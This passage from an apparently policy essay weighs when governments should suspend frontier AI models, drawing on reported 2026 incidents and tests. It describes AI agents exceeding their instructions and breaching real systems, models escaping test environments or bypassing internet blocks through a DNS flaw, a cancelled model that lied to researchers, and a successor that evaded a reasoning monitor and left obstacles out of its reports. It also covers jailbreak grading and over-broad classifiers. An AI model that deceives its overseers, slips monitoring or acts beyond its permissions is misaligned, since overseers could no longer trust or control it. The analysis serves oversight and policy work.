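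The investigation also showed how easily a company can overlook an incident. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that there were few other incidents of the same type, but weaker evidence about other types, because the filter looked for signs of internet access and the reviewer was itself a Claude model.

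The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately enabled internet access in a test that asked Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A suspension that also cut off testers like AISI would have hidden the problem. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. This remedy applies to testing, where the problem arose, and leaves customers' access unchanged.

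Critics of the companies can cite a much larger number. In September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her anonymous sources included failed attempts in the count and said that some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company tries to make its model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

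The Axios figure also means little unless we know how many test runs produced it. The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more, and a 5% rate of misbehaviour in 500,000 runs would produce 25,000 incidents. Some of those tests leave the model no honest way to succeed. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escaping was the only way to solve the task. An official relying on the Axios figure should first find out how many of the incidents affected a real system and what happened in those cases. Some incidents did affect real systems, including those in which OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website.

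METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

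This is good evidence against an emergency order in October 2026, but it will go out of date. If a model is safe mostly because its capabilities are limited, every improvement weakens the argument that it is safe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. An official should therefore treat a six-month-old review as a record of the risk at the time it was written.

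### What an attacker could do

The strongest evidence on misuse came in December, when AISI (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier simulated network, and its designers had not planted a way in. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete even its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

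In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 attempts would be less than 5%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The conditions of the test matter more than its size. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment, where safeguards are on. The results show roughly what an attacker could do with stolen weights, or with a jailbreak that completely defeated the cyber safeguards. An order against the public product would need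 further evidence that its safeguards fail in practice.

A dangerous capability can also justify measures that don't restrict the model. After the AISI result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That advice would apply even if GPT-6.2 Astra were suspended, because other models will probably reach the same level.

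Percentages from simulations need similar care. In an earlier set of AISI tests, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into open-source projects in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The model touched no real systems. The figure would match the real-world rate only if real users put the model in such situations as often as the testers did, and they almost certainly don't.

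### What the model adds

An order should depend on the model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what would happen without it. Even a model that criminals use every day may add little. Suppose hackers would carry out 100 successful break-ins a year with the tools they already have, and 104 once a new model is available. The model's marginal risk is four break-ins a year, even if the hackers use it for all 104.

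Most public statistics on AI harm count reported incidents. TIME reported that accounts of malicious people using AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) recorded 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Such counts can show which harms are spreading, but not how many of the scams would have happened without AI. They also rise when journalists pay more attention to AI.

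Among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, thousands would harm themselves in any year even if the chatbot had no effect. A regulator therefore needs evidence that the product contributed, such as conversations in which it encouraged self-harm, or a higher rate of self-harm among users than among similar people who did not use it.

Regulators must compare the model with other tools attackers can get, including the price and skill those tools require. If a job used to take a specialist a month and a model does it overnight for $50, the marginal risk is large even though the attack was always possible. Anthropic relied on marginal risk in the June dispute when it reported that weaker models could reproduce the results of the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak. A regulator should repeat such a test before accepting the result, because the company that ran it wanted its products restored.

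Companies can also abuse the argument. If five developers sell models with the same flaw, each can say its marginal risk is close to zero because customers could go to the other four. All five may be right even if the models together have made attacks far easier. An order against one company would then achieve little, but a rule covering all five might greatly reduce the risk.

### Grading a jailbreak

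In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a new jailbreak.

The proposal starts from the fact that Anthropic's classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests for dangerous content, are set to refuse many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only some of these requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so the existence of one alone is not evidence of unusual danger.

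The framework scores each jailbreak on four criteria. Suppose, for example, that a university team gets a hosted model to write working attack code for one brand of office router, despite safeguards meant to prevent this.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The team gives three other public models the same task and all of them fail. An experienced specialist estimates that the code saves her two days of a five-day job. This is a fairly high score, because the jailbreak speeds up even an expert.
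- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works. The team tries it on eleven other products and it fails on all of them, so the score is low.
- Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. The team needed about 60 attempts, and somebody had to repair the code by hand. That is a low score too.
- Discoverability is how easily someone else could obtain the technique. The team has told only the developer, but one member mentioned at a conference that such a technique exists. Other specialists will now go looking, so the score is moderate.

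This is a narrow harmful jailbreak, a type that Anthropic usually considers low to moderate in severity. The developer should improve its classifier, and somebody should warn the router's manufacturer. A suspension would be excessive. If someone posted a version online a month later that worked at the first attempt on most network equipment, the last three scores would all become high. A short suspension would then be defensible if the developer could not block the technique within hours.

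The June proposal did not explain how to combine the scores. Adding them up would be a mistake, since a jailbreak that yields nothing beyond what a search engine offers is harmless, even if it is well known and easy to use. Capability gain should probably be a threshold, with the other scores counting only if a jailbreak passes it. The framework also has no separate score for the size of the possible harm, so an official has to add one. It covers only jailbreaks, so it can't be used to assess the Hugging Face breach or a chatbot that harms children.

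### Who has to prove it

The evidence will often be inconclusive, and then the side with the burden of proof loses. The law can require the state to show danger or the company to show safety. American courts put the burden on whoever asks for an injunction. American drug law instead requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

Legislators were still arguing over the rule for AI in late 2026. Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress, and Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, objected that it seemed to create "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

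The best argument for making the state prove danger is that no company can prove safety. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. To be 95% confident that a model fails dangerously in fewer than one conversation in a million, a company would need about three million realistic test conversations without a failure. At 300 million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 300 dangerous failures daily. If the law required proof of safety, every developer would always be in violation, and an official could suspend the products of any he disliked. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this is a practical worry.

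The best argument for making the company prove safety is that it has the evidence. METR had far more access than most regulators, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. Even the researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. If the state has to prove danger from outside, a company improves its legal position by testing and disclosing less. The company also chooses when to release a model and earns the money from it, while other people bear much of the risk.

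Companies' own assessments have also not been reliable enough to accept without scrutiny. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

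The objection to making companies prove safety is strong only if "safety" means having no serious flaws. A company can't prove that, but it can show what it tested, what went wrong and what it fixed. In law, the burden of persuading the judge and the burden of producing evidence can fall on different parties. For a model already in public use, the state should have to persuade the judge that the model poses a specific danger, greater than that from the tools people already have. Once the state has made a plausible case, the company should have to produce its test results and incident records, in confidence if necessary. If the company refuses, or never ran the tests, the judge should be free to assume that the results would have been bad.

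The company should carry more of the burden of proof before it releases a model that is clearly more capable than anything the public can use. A delay at that stage does customers little harm, and nobody outside the company can collect evidence about the model without the company's help. The company should also carry more of the burden before it releases a model's weights openly, because a mistake there is permanent.

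## Whether stopping one company stops the next model

A company that has lost the argument over whether its model is dangerous can still argue that an order to hold it back is pointless, because another developer will release an equally capable model a few months later and expose the public to the same risk. If so, the order would fail the suitability test, because it would burden one company without reducing the harm.

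Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Too many people know how to build a frontier model for any order to suppress the methods.
2. Several rivals are close behind whichever company is ahead.
3. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.
4. Halting one company therefore only changes who releases the next dangerous model, and may favour somebody less careful.

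People who want very different policies use versions of this argument, including the journalist Sebastian Mallaby and the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (The Guardian, 2026), Schneier wrote that "we have opened the AI Pandora's box". He concluded that governments should fund open and well-understood models, whereas a company facing suspension would draw a different lesson.

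Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

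The argument that stopping one company won't stop the next model treats two claims as one. The first, that nobody can keep a capability out of the world forever, is probably true. But to defeat a temporary order, a company needs the second claim, that nobody can usefully delay the capability. Whether a delay is useful depends on how long it lasts and what people do with the time.

### Who else could build the model

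Most of the methods for training a large model are known outside any one company. Researchers have published the general approach. Companies keep many details secret, such as how they select their data, but staff who move between companies take much of that knowledge with them.

Another company would need enough chips, as well as the knowledge, to train the next model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at a site in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, those chips would cost $3 billion, not counting the building or electricity. Perhaps a dozen companies could assemble a cluster that size, nearly all of them in the United States or China, so an official who is told that "someone else" will release the model should ask which company that would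 be.

This barrier gets lower over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in two years, which many more companies and governments could afford. Scarce chips can stop most of the world from matching a new model within a year, but they won't keep a capability rare for a decade.

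Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Distillation only works if the rival can query the stronger model, so keeping the leader's model private may slow its followers too, though probably not by much if they already have strong models of their own.

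The point about open weights is correct, but limited. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, Rescorla (2026) judged that existing models were already capable enough to be useful to attackers. An order against the next model would not affect the models people have already downloaded.

But an authority can still intervene before the next model's weights are released. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's planned open-weight model for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", The Hans India reported in *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI published the model the following month, so an authority would have had the same extra weeks to intervene.

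An order or law that covers only hosted models gives up this chance. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz objected to a proposed bill on the grounds that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model as long as it is open. This objection seems right if open-weight models are close to the frontier, but much less important if they are years behind.

### How far behind the rivals are

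The research group Epoch AI measures the gap between leading models and their followers by combining the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score. It then counts the months until a follower reaches a score the leader already had. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. Subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake because they cover different sets of models, and some of the leading open-weight models came from Meta, an American company.

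These measurements are older than the models that alarmed governments in the summer of 2026. In June, *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) said that the United States had at most six to twelve months before China could compete with the newest American models. This is an estimate, not a measurement, but it fits Epoch's range.

Benchmark scores probably make followers look closer to the leading companies than they are. Developers tune their models to do well on popular tests, and followers may be further behind on tasks that nobody scores, such as a hacking campaign lasting several days. The leading companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so comparing released models understates their lead.

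An average is also a poor guide to any particular skill. A rival that is six months behind overall could be just as good at the one task that worries the official. For example, a general index could not have shown whether other models matched the disputed Fable 5 findings. The official therefore needs a test of the likely rivals on the dangerous task itself.

Suppose the leading company is ready to release a model today, an order stops it for six months, and the nearest rival will have an equally dangerous model in two months. The order protects the public from misuse for two months. For the other four, it still burdens the company and its customers but does little to stop attackers, who can use the rival's model. Extending the order to a year would not lengthen this protection, which lasts roughly as long as the order or the rival's lag, whichever is shorter.

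This limit applies mainly to misuse. If the worry is that a model will break out of its developer's own systems during training, a six-month halt removes that danger at that company for six months, whatever its rivals do. The halt might increase the risks those rivals already run if one of them hurries to win the market, but a rival might equally slow down for fear of being ordered to stop next.

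Politicians use the size of the American lead over China in contradictory ways. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" and meant to stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But a pause of a few weeks would hardly threaten a large lead. If the lead is only a few weeks, a pause could lose it, but a long halt on American companies alone would then do little to prevent misuse. The case against a short pause is strongest if the lead is small and losing it would be very harmful, so anyone who makes that case should explain why a brief loss would matter so much.

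The effect of stopping one company also depends on which competitor benefits. In August, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, while Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An order against OpenAI that month might have favoured Anthropic. Whether that would have made the public safer depends on the two companies' safeguards, which an official can at least compare before signing an order.

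### How OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in 2026 and cancelled a release during the second pause. It acted without an order, so the pauses are better evidence of what a company can do voluntarily than of what a court could force a reluctant company to do. They are still the best available evidence of how long a stop lasts.

The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company halted reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company also stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It quickly restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each type of work separately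 before letting it resume.

OpenAI said it had not paused all research, training or customer-facing products. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold, while smaller-scale training and testing continued.

OpenAI required several safeguards before the riskier work could restart. Programs written by a model had to run in stronger isolation from other systems. New network controls were meant to prevent a single breach from giving a model internet access. The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. If the system flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used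 about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

A regulator could copy much of this into an order, because an inspector can check whether a cluster has internet access or whether an alert reached the right team. OpenAI also required stronger evidence during training that a model was behaving as intended, which is harder to check because the company didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

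Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI had told the White House it planned to delay the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. Axios noted that OpenAI was keeping its most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

The second pause became public on Friday 25 September. Earlier that day, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, Condon reported, they found developer keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,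 said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a weak condition for resuming because it doesn't name the safeguards, and OpenAI, which wants to restart, decides whether it is confident.

On Monday 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised reports that it had disobeyed instructions,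 tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made those faults more dangerous. Florida filed its motion against the company the same day, according to *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026).

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The pause would therefore have begun on about 20 September, but Condon reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after the disclosure on 25 September. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. It had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

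Anyone who relied on the September statement would have believed for three weeks that training was still paused. A judge cannot decide whether an order is still needed using information that out of date. If a court accepts a voluntary pause in place of an injunction, it should require the company to report when work stops and restarts, and to give notice before the restart.

Radar Digital also reported that experimental models had got around a block on internet access by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI had announced its new network controls only in August, and either they had not yet reached these systems or they did not work there. An outside inspection before the first restart might have caught either problem.

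### What came out at the end of the pause

On 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's safety tests. The cancelled model had been due in October, so its replacement arrived between 17 and 47 days after the planned launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model for customers' hardest projects.

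The cancellation shows that a release can be stopped. The public never got GPT-6.1 Astra, and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. It also shows that stopping one model can gain very little time, at least when the company can keep working on the next one. An order that names a model by its version number could become useless within two months, while one that names a capability or a failed test would also cover the successor.

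The evidence that the delay made the product safer is mixed. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. But on most alignment tests GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, and it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is a form of dishonesty, and honesty was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on the model OpenAI cancelled.

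Mowshowitz reads the results more pessimistically. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it does elsewhere, so the same score can hide worse behaviour. He therefore concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. The inference is plausible but not certain, because a model can notice a test without changing what it does. Still, a regulator should not accept unchanged test scores as proof that a pause has worked.

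GPT-6.2 Astra was also more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI judged that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and was the first model the company had released that met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning that it could contribute substantially to building better AI. The 50 days allowed time for better containment, but the new model also needed more of it.

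### What a delay is good for

A delay is useful if somebody can finish a specific piece of protective work before it ends. Engineers can remove a training cluster's internet access in days or weeks, for example, and other people can check the result. But nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably honest, so a court can't estimate how long a company would need to do it. An order that suspends a product until its model is reliably honest may become a permanent ban that nobody decided to impose.

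Cyber defence is the clearest case for a short delay. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. Suppose a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and software companies with early access could fix 10 a day. Delaying the public release by 60 days would let them fix 600 before most attackers could use the model to find them.

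Those repairs are permanent, so the benefit remains after a rival releases a similar model. The argument about rivals therefore does not defeat the case for a short delay. Defenders lose nothing if a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent model on day 61, and a release on day 30 would still leave 300 flaws fixed.

However, the defenders need the model during the delay. If an order cuts them off along with everyone else, they can find only the flaws that older tools reveal, and much of the 60 days is wasted. A staged release, like the one OpenAI used for Astra's cyber abilities, uses the time much better than a complete suspension. It carries some risk, since each additional organisation with access gives an attacker another place to steal the model from.

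Other protective work is slower. Hospitals and water companies often run old software that they can't update quickly, some of which nobody maintains any more. A two-month delay will do little for them. A longer one might help, but only if somebody pays for the upgrades, and organisations tend to put off such spending until the danger is obvious.

Blocking a company's releases can also lead to a bigger jump in capability when the order ends, because the company can keep buying chips and improving its methods in the meantime. Society would then have less chance to adjust than if it had met the intermediate versions one at a time. This is a reason to specify in the order what work may continue. In August, OpenAI kept running small training experiments while it held back the largest run, which let it study the risk without going straight to a much more capable model.

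Delaying a model before its first release also achieves more than withdrawing it for the same length of time afterwards, even if the model is hosted. The earlier delay disrupts few customers and gives rivals less to work with. Once the model is public, rivals know the capability is possible, may have copied some of it through distillation, and have a commercial reason to match it.

### One company, one country or everyone

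Halting one company's model can limit misuse only until its nearest rival has a comparable model, so the effect will last longer if the halt covers the rival too. An American frontier developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer. If a rule covered all of them, the relevant gap would be the one with China, which averages about seven months according to Epoch. That is long enough for a good deal of protective work.

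Companies would find it hard to arrange a joint slowdown themselves. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law, and each would worry that the others were cheating. By September, Condon reported, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, but neither could make the other slow down. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies have asked the federal government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to Rep. Lieu's office. A rule covering every company would also answer any complaint that one was being singled out, but Congress would probably have to pass it.

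The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, has proposed going much further. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable AI until it can proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe applications.

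The draft would ban new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those that take between 10²² and 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model when OpenAI released it in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 20 times the proposed limit.

MIRI assumes that the countries will not trust each other, so most of the scheme is about verification. Members would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, introduced in 2022, and keep such clusters in facilities where inspectors could check their use. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and protected whistleblowers would help find hidden sites.

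Some arithmetic shows why the threshold is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 100 would take less than ten months, and a site with 100,000 could take about seven hours. Inspectors can therefore tolerate missing a few small clusters, but not a medium-sized data centre.

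The most serious technical objection is that methods keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 20 times the limit today would fit under it in about three years. MIRI proposes banning some AI research as well, including work that would make training much more efficient. A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can do research on paper or on ordinary computers. In the United States, a ban on publishing such work would also face a First Amendment challenge. MIRI acknowledges that advances in AI methods could make the agreement less effective.

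To enforce its rules, the draft treaty allows members to take protective action against those who break them, which as a last resort could mean destroying their AI hardware. Between nuclear powers, such a threat could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. MIRI would reply that unchecked development is more dangerous still, but someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or decades away has little reason to accept the risks of enforcement.

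If the halt lasted for years, it would also do great harm, because people would lose the medicines and other discoveries that better models might have produced. The countries would also need to agree on when AI had become safe enough to resume. OpenAI could not set a precise condition for ending an 11-day pause, so rival governments seem unlikely to agree on one for a pause of decades.

MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist. In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and Trump ruled out slowing American development in the same week. Sharing information is a much smaller commitment than letting inspectors into data centres. But governments could start now on some of the tools for enforcing a halt, such as a register of large chip clusters, without agreeing to halt anything. A register would also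 help a single country, since a court that orders a company to stop training needs a way to find out whether it has stopped.

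## What can be ordered short of a suspension

A company facing a suspension will usually offer something milder, such as a better filter or an age check. An official should treat the offer as an alternative only if it reduces the same risk to a similar degree, someone outside the company can check that it works, and it takes effect in time. An age limit on ChatGPT would have done nothing to prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's research systems. A filter that takes six weeks to build would come too late for a jailbreak already circulating online, though it may be a good reason to end a suspension after six weeks.

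The phrase "a similar degree" is open to interpretation. Suppose suspending a model would prevent 20 serious break-ins a year and a filter would prevent 17. On a strict reading, the filter isn't equally effective, so the suspension passes the necessity test. It may still fail on balance, because preventing three more break-ins a year has to justify taking the model away from everyone. Officials can also combine measures, so they should compare the suspension with the best combination available.

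### Disclosure and incident reports

The lightest order leaves access unchanged but requires a company to publish how it tested a model, what limits it built in and what has gone wrong. Disclosure addresses the concern that outsiders can't judge the danger, and it sometimes leads the company to change the product without a further order.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers found the paragraph within hours and protested. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that by the next day Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the limit visible. Users would have struggled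 to detect the weakened answers themselves, so the protest depended on Anthropic's disclosure.

Disclosure fails when a company leaves something out or doesn't notice it in time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack. A regulator can look for gaps by comparing the company's reports with those of victims, cloud hosts and independent researchers. For example, if a research group reports an attempted break-in that the company hasn't confirmed, the regulator can demand the logs for the dates involved. But disclosure alone will rarely replace a suspension, because it doesn't reduce the danger it reveals.

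### Outside auditors inside the company

An authority could also require a company to admit independent specialists, show them its unreleased models and logs, and let them report to the authority without the company's permission. This would address dangers that start inside the company, which suspending the public product would not.

The auditors' access matters more than their independence. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They tested only publicly available models, so a similar exchange in 2026 could not have found a fault in the unreleased research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to what a regulator needs, although Anthropic kept much of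 the most informative evidence out of the published versions.

Auditors can fail because the company shows them too little, because they want to be invited back, or because there is too much to read. Anthropic had to search about 481 million transcripts for one kind of incident. A regulator can test the auditors by having engineers plant a few staged incidents in the logs and counting how many the auditors report. Auditors also need weeks to learn a company's systems, so they are useful in an emergency only if they are already there.

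### Classifiers and weaker fallback models

A classifier can block one dangerous use of a model and leave its other uses available. When Fable 5's biology classifier detects a risky request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, and tells the user. Anthropic also added a classifier to end the June suspension.

Anthropic set such a filter too broadly when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. As a result, people asking about their lab results or symptoms were often sent to the weaker model. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut the number of biology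 queries sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Under the revised rules, most of the requests it had been diverting were safe to answer.

Fable 5 is still blocked from virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Blocking only harmful work is difficult because it can look the same as helpful work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

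Some over-blocking is almost unavoidable because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day and ten come from someone planning harm. A classifier that catches nearly all ten but wrongly stops 2% of the harmless questions will block about 20,000 harmless questions, or 2,000 for each dangerous one. The classifier is still much better than a suspension for people who don't need help with biology, but for a virologist the two are nearly the same. Anthropic says the alternative to using a classifier was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

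In cybersecurity, blocking too many requests can make the public less safe. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models, and that OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A regulator can detect over-blocking from complaints and from the share of requests that fall back, but can't tell from that share what the classifier misses. An 85% drop in fallbacks could mean that the classifier has become more accurate or just laxer. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still "generally" trigger for harmful and dual-use research content. An inspector should ask what percentage of that content triggers it, and should test it with disguised dangerous requests before and after each change.

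### Cutting off one account or agent

A company that hosts a model can disable a login or stop a running agent in minutes without affecting anyone else's access. This is the obvious remedy for one dangerous user, if the company knows who that user is.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to a limited number of companies. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. About two weeks later they reportedly still had access. They had not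 used it for cyberattacks, seemingly only because they chose not to.

Agents can also work in groups. Hundreds of them coordinated in the July break-in, so stopping one would have left the others running. An order to stop agents should therefore cover the whole group, any passwords it has obtained and its internet access. To check compliance, a regulator can stage an alarm and time the company's response. It can also ask how many banned users the company has caught opening new accounts, since a large service that has caught none probably isn't checking for them.

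### Age limits

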